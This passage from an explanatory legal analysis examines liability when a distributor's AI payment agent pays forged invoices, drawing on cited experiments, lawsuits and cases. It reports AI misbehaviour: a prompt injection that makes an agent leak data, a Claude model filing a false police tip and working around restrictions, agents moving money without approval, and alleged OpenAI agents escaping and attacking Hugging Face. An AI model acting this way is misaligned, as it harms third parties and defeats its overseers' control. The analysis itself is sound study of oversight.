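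The security principle of least privilege means giving a user or program only the access it needs for its task. For a payment agent, this means restricting more than the maximum payment. The table applies one narrower setting at a time to the same twelve payment requests, assuming that the only existing limit was the bank's $250,000 cap and the distributor had set none of its own.

| Permission | What the distributor allowed | Narrower setting | Effect on the weekend |
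|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $250,000 per payment | Bank holds anything above $25,000 for a person's approval | Stops all twelve payments |
| Payees | Any bank account | Only accounts a person has verified | Stops all twelve |
| Speed | No limit on the total | $100,000 a day | Stops six, saving $240,000 |
| Duration | Credential works at all hours | Credential works only in weekday office hours | Holds all twelve until Monday |
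| Reversibility | Money leaves at once | Payments to new accounts wait one working day | Leaves time to cancel them on Monday |
| Separation of duties | Agent reads the approval mark and releases the money | A separate system checks for a real approval before release | Stops all twelve |

Some of these settings are easy to evade if used alone. A fraudster who learned about the $25,000 cap could send twelve invoices for $24,000 each and collect $288,000. A daily limit of $50,000 would reduce that to $144,000. Restricting payees is more effective against forged invoices, because the fraudster needs the money to reach a new account.

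The right limits depend on the agent's job. Restricting a shopping agent to verified payees would make it almost useless if its user wanted it to find new shops, so a low spending limit suits it better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, one agent had permission to buy itself a gift for less than $5 and offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. With that limit, a poor choice of gift would cost little.

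A temporary permission should also end when the task does. Citigroup, by contrast, raised a trading threshold in 2020 and had still not reviewed it two years later. Gong and colleagues go further and propose that each authorisation should cover one exact payment, expire quickly and work only once. If the system cannot confirm an approval, it should refuse the payment or refer it to a person.

Their tests also illustrate the value of a limit outside the agent. They simulated 36 attacks, including substituted payees, missing approvals and prompt injection. An agent with direct access to the payment system let all 36 through. When the software running the agent performed some common checks, 20 attacks still got through. The separate control program stopped all 36 and accepted all eight legitimate payments, though the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules.

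No court would require all six narrower settings, so the integrator would do better to identify one cheap precaution that would have prevented the loss. It can easily find one in the distributor's own instructions. The distributor told the agent to seek approval for payments above $25,000, which shows that it recognised the danger of larger payments. But it relied on the agent to follow that instruction when its bank could have enforced the same threshold for $2,000 a year.

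A judge would probably find the credential too wide on those facts. The distributor would have a reasonable answer if its bank had offered no lower cap, or if the integrator had assured it that the agent could not release a payment without a genuine approval.

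## Judging whether the monitoring was adequate

The agent had already sent $120,000 when the alert reached the distributor's inbox at 02:00 on Saturday, and it sent the other $360,000 while nobody was watching. If the distributor sues its integrator, the integrator will therefore blame the monitoring as well as the credential, and try to show that a reasonable business would have stopped the payments sooner.

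### What a court would test

A business can call almost anything monitoring, from a staffed control room to unread emails, so a court would examine the individual parts of the monitoring system. Suppose the distributor's accounting software emailed the finance team whenever the agent sent more than $100,000 to one account within 24 hours.

| Question | What the distributor had | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
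| What did the software measure? | The total paid to each account | It did not compare payments with the approval system |
| What triggered an alert? | More than $100,000 in 24 hours | Three payments had to go out first |
| Who received it? | A shared finance inbox | Nobody read it at weekends |
| Would the reader have understood it? | The subject line was "Threshold notice" | It gave no payee or amount |
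| Could the reader have stopped the agent? | Only the IT manager could suspend the credential | The email did not include the manager's number |
| How quickly did anybody respond? | 55 hours | The agent was paying every four hours |

A failure in any row can make the others useless, as happened at Knight Capital when staff overlooked 97 warning emails. Even if a clerk had opened the distributor's email at 02:05 and understood it, the clerk would still have needed a way to suspend the credential.

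Deployers can easily get the first row wrong, because a monitor detects only what someone thought to measure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions its Claude models took on live websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

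According to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The model's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but did not rule out sending forms. The tip did little harm because the police had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, but they still called the delay "unacceptable". A company that took 72 days to find a mistaken payment would have much less chance of recovering the money.

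Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a much faster monitor for a different problem. If a model tries to break out of a test environment, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The same design would suit payments very well, but someone would first have to define a suspicious payment, because a monitor that looks for break-outs could easily miss an agent submitting an ordinary web form.

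### Before, during and after a payment

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms for human oversight roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results.

Approval before a payment can prevent the whole loss, even when a single payment is irreversible, if the reviewer can see what is wrong. Live supervision usually cannot stop the payment that first arouses suspicion, but it can stop the next one. Later review prevents a repeat and sometimes helps recover money, as when Comerica got back most of what the criminal took from Experi-Metal.

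In the distributor's case, a working approval gate could have saved all $480,000. The value of live supervision depends on when somebody stops the agent:

| When somebody stops the agent | Payments prevented | Money saved |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 03:00, an hour after the alert | Nine | $360,000 |
| Saturday 09:00 | Eight | $320,000 |
| Sunday 09:00 | Two | $80,000 |
| Monday 09:00 | None | $0 |

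The distributor lost only one payment in the six hours between the first two rows, so it is hard to argue that such a small business should have had somebody on call overnight. If the chance of such a weekend is again 3% a year, a 15-minute check every Saturday and Sunday morning would cost about $1,040 a year in wages, at $40 an hour, and prevent an average of $9,600 a year in losses. Overnight cover would prevent only another $1,200 a year. A judge could reasonably expect the morning check and excuse the lack of a night shift.

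A better trigger for the alert would have helped more than having someone read it sooner. If the software had checked the approval system for a matching entry, it would have sent its alert at 18:00 on Friday, when somebody may still have been in the office. Stopping the agent within an hour of that alert would have prevented eleven payments, totalling $440,000.

### When watching is too slow

A one-hour response works here only because the agent paid slowly. If it had sent the same twelve payments four minutes apart, the alert would have arrived eight minutes after the first payment, and the last payment would have followed 36 minutes later. Someone who took the full hour to respond would have saved nothing. Kolt doubts that monitoring can control agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. EU trading rules require alerts within five seconds, but they also require automatic blocks.

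Irreversible payments create the same problem even when the agent is slow. If the distributor's agent had sent a single payment of $250,000 in digital currency, a supervisor who noticed it afterward could not have stopped it and probably could not have recovered the money.

In these cases, the reasonable precaution is to set a limit beforehand, which the deployer can base on the longest period when nobody will be watching. The distributor's office was empty for 63 hours, from 18:00 on Friday to 09:00 on Monday. The credential allowed any number of payments, so the agent could have emptied the account in that time. If the bank had enforced a limit of $50,000 a day, the agent could have lost at most $200,000, because the period covered parts of four calendar days. A court has less reason to expect somebody to be watching at 02:00 when the limit is tighter.

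### How well people catch an agent's errors

A deployer that relies on human approval assumes that people will notice mistakes. Recent experiments suggest that they often do not, and that whether they do depends heavily on what they see on the screen.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into the report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report, and nothing in the request looks wrong because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

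The researchers gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of which broke the user's restrictions, and divided the volunteers among four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
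| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The gap between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the improvement over a short description is large. The distributor receives about 600 invoices a year above $25,000, so an extra 22 seconds on each would add less than four hours a year. An integrator that supplied the barest screen would struggle to justify that choice on grounds of cost. Even so, the volunteers with the best screen approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A clerk who sees one forgery in thousands of invoices may be less alert than they were.

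People also approve things they never asked for. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 excessive ones they saw. About a third of these participants accepted $12 travel insurance, and about a third accepted a $25 airport lounge pass.

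Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. Most of its members chose to be asked each time, and the group then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants reported feeling highly in control whichever design they used. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have liked the idea of travel insurance, particularly as no real money was involved.

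More information does not always lead to better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve technology company employees supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another case, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the browser showed only two.

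The researchers later tested a new display on another twelve people. It helped them find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The sample was small, but the result suggests that deployers can't rely on a reviewer's confidence as evidence of a good review.

Live supervision has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight online tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. Hossain and colleagues reported that oversight helped people avoid manipulative web pages but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

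Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed computer code written by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

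Some evidence is more favourable to human review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. A finance clerk who checks the company's own bills is more like the experts, but also needs time to investigate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

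### Approval in name only

An approval is nominal if the person would have approved almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose this setting because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

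*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests signs of declining attention that a court could look for in approval records. Reviewers may spend less time on each request while approving just as many, spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones, or disagree with the agent less often over time.

If a clerk at the distributor approved 300 invoices in an hour and refused none, the clerk would have spent an average of 12 seconds on each. Volunteers in Hossain's experiment took longer than that with the barest screen, and they still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The clerk's approvals could still bind the distributor, because its bank would see only that an authorised employee had approved the payments. But they would be poor evidence that the distributor had taken reasonable care.

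Critics of human oversight object that it puts the blame on a person who had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. The clerk did not choose the workload, design the screen or decide how the agent would read invoices.

Vicarious liability partly answers this objection. The distributor could not avoid a finding of fault by blaming its clerk, though the clerk might still lose their job. But a consumer has no employer to absorb the loss. If the traveller taps "approve" on the fortieth prompt of the day, her bank will treat the $3,000 payment as one she authorised.

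*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition that would help judges here: the system's behaviour should be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A judge could ask whether the reviewer had the relevant facts, enough time and the power to refuse. If the distributor allowed 12 seconds per invoice, the fault lies with whoever set that pace. If the integrator's screen hid a change in the supplier's bank details, much of the fault lies with the integrator. But a reviewer who ignored a clear warning despite having time to investigate it did have control.

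Telling reviewers about automation bias is not enough. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of it, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may treat this as only a duty to notify people. A notice would not have given the clerk more time. Rotating reviewers and adding test forgeries to the queue to see whether anyone catches them would help more.

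### Warnings from earlier errors

A business may reasonably check an agent less often after a year without mistakes. Once the agent makes a mistake, the business knows that a similar error is more likely than it had assumed, so a precaution that was too expensive before may now be worth its cost.

The earlier error has to reveal the same weakness as the later loss, but it need not be large. Suppose that two weeks before the weekend of the loss, the agent had paid a $900 invoice with a false approval mark, and the recipient had returned the money. The distributor would have known that the agent accepted false approvals, and it would struggle to defend leaving alerts unread for a whole weekend. If the agent had only misspelled a supplier's name, the distributor would have learned little about the risk of forged invoices.

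A company can also learn from how other companies' agents behave. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that in most of its cases, Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A deployer that knows this should monitor refused payments as well as completed ones, because an agent whose payment is refused may look for another way to pay.

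A company can have legal notice of a warning that nobody read. Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, an organisation has notice of a fact from the time the fact would have reached the person handling the transaction if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information, and following them. The section applies to transactions under the Code, but a judge in a negligence case would probably ask, similarly, what the distributor should have known by Saturday morning.

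When a company fixes an agent after an error, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant in US federal court from using the fix to prove that the company had been negligent. If the company leaves the fault alone and the agent makes the same mistake again, the claimant can use records of the first error to show that the company knew about the danger.

### When directors answer for ignored warnings

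Directors rarely pay personally for poor monitoring. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996). Richards, Layton & Finger's *What Is Oversight?* (2019) explains that a claimant must show either that the board "utterly failed" to set up a system for reporting critical risks, or that it set one up and then failed to monitor it. Delaware courts also require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant to win on.

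In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder alleged that the board of Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Listeria in the company's products had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019), the court gave directors great discretion over the design of a monitoring system but said they must at least try to have a reasonable one.

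Food safety was critical to a company that sold nothing but ice cream. Control over payments might be just as critical to a company whose main business is moving customers' money with AI agents. It is less clearly critical to a distributor that uses one agent to pay its bills.

Delaware judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for ignoring a business risk when the company broke no law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers had used to reach its customers. The board's committees had reported poorly on cybersecurity, but the judge did not find bad faith. A claim over a fraudster's forged invoices would face the same difficulty.

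The distributor's directors would almost certainly escape liability for one unread email, because nobody had told them about it. They would be at greater risk if auditors had warned them twice that the agent accepted false approvals, and the minutes showed they had knowingly done nothing. Since a 2023 decision involving McDonald's, company officers have owed a similar duty within their own areas, so a finance chief who concealed the warnings from the board could also face a claim. Any damages would normally go to the company, on whose behalf the shareholder sues, not to a supplier or bank that had lost money.

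English law makes it easier to hold directors liable. Under section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and a company can sue them for carelessness without proving bad faith. They can delegate work but must still supervise it, as the High Court held in *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999) when it disqualified three former Barings directors. A trader, Nick Leeson, had hidden the losses that destroyed the bank. Months before the collapse, internal auditors had warned that Leeson controlled both the trading in Singapore and the office that recorded it. Similarly, the distributor's agent both checked the approvals and released the money.

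## Claims against developers and suppliers

The distributor's agent could check its own approvals. If the integrator built it that way, the distributor will want the integrator to pay some or all of the $480,000. The distributor may also consider suing the developer of the underlying model, but it probably has no contract with the developer, which makes that claim much harder.

### What the supplier promised

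To win a contract claim, the distributor must prove that the integrator made a promise and broke it, and that the breach caused the loss. It may not have to prove that the integrator was careless. If the contract said that the agent would never release a payment above $25,000 without a person's approval, the integrator broke that promise on Friday at 18:00, however carefully it had worked. A promise to configure the agent with reasonable skill is weaker, because the court must decide what a competent integrator would have done.

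The law adds some promises that a contract doesn't state. American sellers of goods normally promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, even if the contract doesn't say so. US courts have often treated packaged software as goods but are less consistent about online services, the form in which most customers get AI agents. English law requires services to be provided with reasonable care and skill, and a business that sells digital content to a consumer must supply content of satisfactory quality.

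Suppliers limit these promises in their terms. Under its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI provided the service "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. A customer paying $20 a month could therefore claim at most $240, or 8% of the traveller's $3,000 hotel bill. Anthropic warned in its consumer terms from the same year that its assistant's actions might contain errors or not work as the user intended. In their business terms, both companies capped liability based on 12 months' fees.

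If the distributor paid its integrator $3,000 a month under a contract with a similar cap, it could recover at most $36,000, or 7.5% of its loss, even if it proved breach.

### When a court sets the cap aside

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a liability cap in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a council used the company's software to count residents for a local tax. An error inflated the count by about 3,000 people, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The supplier's terms capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of liability insurance, and the Court of Appeal agreed, although it reduced the damages. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap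 because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract on roughly equal terms.

New York courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, except where the supplier was grossly negligent. Two cases about alarm companies show how high that standard is. In *Sommer v Federal Signal* (1992), a company monitoring a Manhattan skyscraper's fire alarms allegedly ignored several signals after its dispatcher misunderstood a telephone call. New York's highest court held that a jury could find gross negligence. A year later, in *Colnaghi v Jewelers Protection Services*, burglars entered an art dealer's premises through a skylight that the alarm company had failed to wire. The same court held that this was not gross negligence.

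An integrator that overlooked a payment limit resembles the company that missed the skylight. It would be closer to the company in *Sommer* if it had seen its agents accept false approvals for other customers and done nothing.

### Statements about what the agent can do

A customer may also avoid a liability cap by proving misrepresentation. It must show that the supplier made a false statement of fact and that relying on the statement caused it to lose money. In England, a supplier that made such a statement to win the contract must then prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing it. In the United States, the customer usually must prove that the supplier was careless or dishonest.

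The exact wording matters a great deal, because "the agent cannot release a payment without a person's approval" is a statement of fact, while "our agent is brilliant with money" is sales talk. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to ask permission before consequential actions such as purchases. That statement describes the training and does not guarantee that the model will always ask. An integrator that told its customers "it always asks" would have trouble defending the claim, since agents in Rupawalla's banking tests often moved money without proper approval.

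Many contracts state that the customer did not rely on anything said outside the written agreement. Such a clause can defeat a claim based on a sales demonstration, but it rarely protects a supplier that lied. In *BSkyB v HP Enterprise Services* (2010), a supplier had falsely claimed that it had properly worked out how long a customer service system would take to build. The High Court found that one of the supplier's managers knew this was untrue, so the contract's £30 million liability cap did not apply to the fraud claim. The supplier's owner later settled for £318 million.

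Regulators can also punish exaggerated claims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

### Careless design and missing warnings

To prove negligent design, the distributor would need to show that the integrator could reasonably have built something safer, such as the separate control program that Gong and colleagues tested. The integrator would answer that the loss was purely economic and that the contract already covered the subject. American courts often refuse to let a business recover money through a negligence claim when its contract does not allow it. English courts are more willing to allow claims in both contract and negligence, but a well-drafted liability cap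 covers negligence too.

The developer is even better protected, because it probably never dealt with the distributor. A court would expect the distributor to sue the integrator, which could then sue the developer under the contract between them. US judges have also generally declined to hold software suppliers to the standards of a profession such as medicine. In *Chatlos Systems v National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court refused to create a new claim for "computer malpractice".

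A claim for failure to warn has three parts:

- The supplier knew, or should have known, of a danger that the user was unlikely to recognise.
- It did not give an adequate warning.
- The user would have acted differently if it had.

The distributor knew that large payments were risky, but it may not have known that its agent could mistake words on an invoice for a manager's approval. It could plausibly argue that if the integrator had warned it of this, it would have paid its bank $2,000 a year to enforce the limit. It would not have learned of this specific risk from a notice that "AI can make mistakes."

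A specific warning weakens a customer's case against the supplier. On the day ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly advised users to give agents only the minimum access they needed for a task. A user who read that and then gave an agent unlimited access to a bank account would find it hard to argue that OpenAI had failed to mention the risk. In many US states, a supplier may also have to warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale, and a company that can quickly email all its customers has little excuse for not doing so.

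### Is an agent a product?

Product liability attracts claimants because it requires no contract and, in its strict form, no proof of carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that US law recognises defects in design, manufacturing and warnings, and that an injured person can sue any company in the supply chain. But the paper points out that software is partly a product and partly a service, and that agents look more like services as they become more autonomous. Courts usually judge services by whether the provider took reasonable care.

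Some judges have been willing to treat AI software as a product. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app proceed after a teenager's suicide. But American product liability generally excludes purely economic loss, and the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not cover it either. Persuading a court that an agent is a product would therefore do little to help a claimant recover a mistaken payment.

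### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, settles that software is a product. This includes an AI agent, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, after the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the starting date by a day. An agent placed on the market before that date stays under the old rules, but a substantial update would probably bring it under the new ones.

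The directive removes many of the obstacles that claimants face elsewhere:

- A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- If a fraudster exploits a security weakness that makes the product defective, the manufacturer's liability does not fall. This should cover many prompt injections.
- A manufacturer cannot exclude or cap its liability by contract, and a warning does not make a defective product safe.
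- A court can presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

The distributor gets none of these benefits, because only individuals can claim and the directive does not compensate pure economic loss. The traveller is an individual, but she cannot claim either because she has lost only money. The cloud company's customers in Alice's case would also have difficulty, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of personal data but treats leaks separately. Customers whose documents became public would have to rely on other law, such as data protection law.

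The rule on destroyed data could still help with some financial losses. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of the key to a consumer's personal cryptocurrency wallet. The directive compensates material losses caused by destroying data, so the consumer could argue that the manufacturer owes her the value of the coins. A court might reject this as a claim for pure economic loss, but her argument has support in the directive's text.

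The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Claims for money lost through a supplier's carelessness therefore still depend on national law. French law compensates purely economic loss fairly readily, while German negligence law usually does not.

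### What AB 316 leaves to the defendant

California's AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the law as a response to cases such as chatbots coaxing children into self-harm, but the statute refers to "a harm" with no exception for financial loss, which makes it broader than the EU directive in that respect. The law would cover the developer, the integrator and the distributor.

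The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, dispute causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence that somebody else was at fault. An analysis from the California Legislature records that the Senate added amendments in September 2025 to clarify the defences and evidence that remain. If California law applied to the distributor's claim, the integrator's arguments would fare as follows:

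| Integrator's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The model made the payments autonomously, so the integrator is not responsible | No |
| The fraudster's forged invoices caused the loss | Yes |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would accept a false approval | Yes, though published tests make it hard to believe |
| The distributor left the alert unread for 55 hours | Yes |
| The contract caps liability at $36,000 | Yes |

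A supplier might try to recast the first argument as the third by saying that the model is so unpredictable that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Blycha and colleagues answer that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of using it. Most of the cases they cite come from outside the United States, but a California judge has good reason to agree, because otherwise defendants could avoid the statute by rewording their defence.

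AB 316 does not create a new duty of care, so it does not remove the obstacle of pure economic loss.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the conduct of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, hundreds of agents running on experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that the alleged attack involved 700 agents and 17,600 actions. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

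California alleges unlawful and unfair business practices under its Unfair Competition Law, including misleading statements about safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges a public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

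OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). The case is at an early stage and the allegations are unproven. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated the allegations.

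Even if California wins, the same statute would not help the distributor much. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private claimants can obtain court orders and recover money the defendant took from them, but not damages, and it was the fraudster who took the $480,000. A separate suit against five AI developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks only for court orders. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT may produce more law on compensation, because it includes claims for negligence and strict liability and seeks damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

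### Indemnities and insurance

Gabison and Xian suggest that suppliers and users should divide the risk by contract, because suppliers cannot anticipate every use and users cannot easily detect defects. They can do this through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to protect business customers against certain intellectual property claims, but those promises did not cover mistaken payments. Business terms also commonly require the customer to indemnify the supplier against claims arising from the customer's use of the software.

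The distributor could have asked its integrator for an indemnity, with a separate limit of $500,000, covering any payment that the agent released without genuine approval. That would have been worth far more than the ordinary right to sue for $36,000. But a small integrator can pay only as much as its own money and insurance allow.

An integrator's professional liability policy normally covers a customer's financial loss from poor work, but some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the use or development of AI, for professional and directors' liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Those apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so the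 Berkley exclusion matters more to a customer claiming for financial loss.

The distributor may have its own crime insurance, but US courts have disagreed about whether computer fraud cover extends to payments a policyholder was tricked into making. In *Apache v Great American* (2016), criminals posing as a supplier persuaded an oil company to change the supplier's bank details. The Fifth Circuit held that the policy did not cover the loss, because the fraudulent email was only incidental to payments the company had authorised. In *American Tooling Center v Travelers* (2018), the Sixth Circuit required an insurer to cover about $834,000 that a manufacturer had sent to a fraudster in a similar scheme.

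The distributor could argue that its loss followed more directly from the use of a computer than either of these did, because no employee made a decision between the forged invoice and the payment. Its policy may still have a much lower limit for payments made through deception. An insurer that pays can usually take over the distributor's claim against the integrator, but the $36,000 cap would also apply to the insurer.

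In 2025 the insurer Armilla began offering specialist policies through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. A buyer should check that such a policy covers money stolen from the customer as well as claims by other people.

### The $250,000 default

Suppose the integrator's set-up program requested the highest limit the distributor's bank allowed, and nobody changed it. The integrator chose that default and should have known that many customers would keep it. If the integrator also wrote the $25,000 threshold into the agent's instructions, it knew that the distributor wanted a person to approve larger payments and that the credential did not require that approval.

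The integrator can reasonably answer that other customers may need to pay invoices of $250,000, and that only the distributor could buy the extra control from its bank. These are good reasons not to impose a $25,000 cap on every customer, but they do not explain why the integrator failed to ask the distributor during set-up what limit it wanted, which would have taken almost no effort.

Whether the integrator was at fault therefore depends largely on the job it agreed to do. The amounts below assume that New York law applies and do not include any reduction for the distributor's own carelessness.

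| What the integrator did | Likely result | Most the distributor could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Sold the software and clearly asked the distributor to choose a limit | Not at fault | $0 |
| Agreed to configure the payment controls, knew about the $25,000 threshold and left the credential at $250,000 without comment | Breach of contract | $36,000 |
| Did the same after seeing its agents accept false approvals for other customers | Possibly gross negligence | $480,000 |
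| Knowingly lied that the agent could not release a large payment without a person's approval | Fraud | $480,000 |

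## Linking the loss to the failure and dividing it

Even if the integrator broke a promise to configure the payment controls, the distributor can recover only the loss that the breach caused. The court must also decide whether the fraudster's crime relieves the integrator of responsibility, whether the distributor could have got some of the money back, and how much the distributor's own carelessness should reduce its damages.

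### What would have happened otherwise

Courts first apply the but-for test, which asks whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's breach. According to Noema, Americans who sue AI developers for negligence must prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm.

That is easy to prove for a technical limit. A $25,000 cap would have stopped all twelve payments, because the bank's computer only had to compare each amount with the cap. The integrator's best reply is that the fraudster would have switched to $24,000 invoices, so the cap would have saved only $192,000. The integrator would need evidence that the fraudster knew about the cap or would have discovered it in time.

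Causation is harder to prove when the missing safeguard is a human reviewer, because the court has to guess what that person would have noticed. In Hossain's experiment, volunteers refused about 76% of unsafe requests with the best approval screen but only 45% with the barest one. A civil claimant must show that the reviewer would more likely than not have refused the payment. On those rates, the distributor could show this for Friday's first payment if the reviewer would have had the best screen, but not if they would have had the barest.

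The distributor's case is stronger if the court considers the whole weekend. If each decision were independent, a reviewer whose screen showed the least information would approve both of the first two payments only about 30% of the time, and stopping the agent at the second would still have saved $440,000. The real figure is probably higher, because someone who trusts a familiar supplier's name once is likely to trust it again. Records of the forgeries that the distributor's own staff had caught would be better evidence than this estimate.

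English courts use a different method when the outcome depended on what an outsider would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that a claimant must prove what it would itself have done, but can recover for losing a real and substantial chance that the outsider would have acted differently. Suppose the integrator carelessly failed to enrol the distributor in a service where bank staff check large payments against a supplier's usual account. If there was a 40% chance that the staff would have spotted the fraud, the distributor could claim 40% of its loss.

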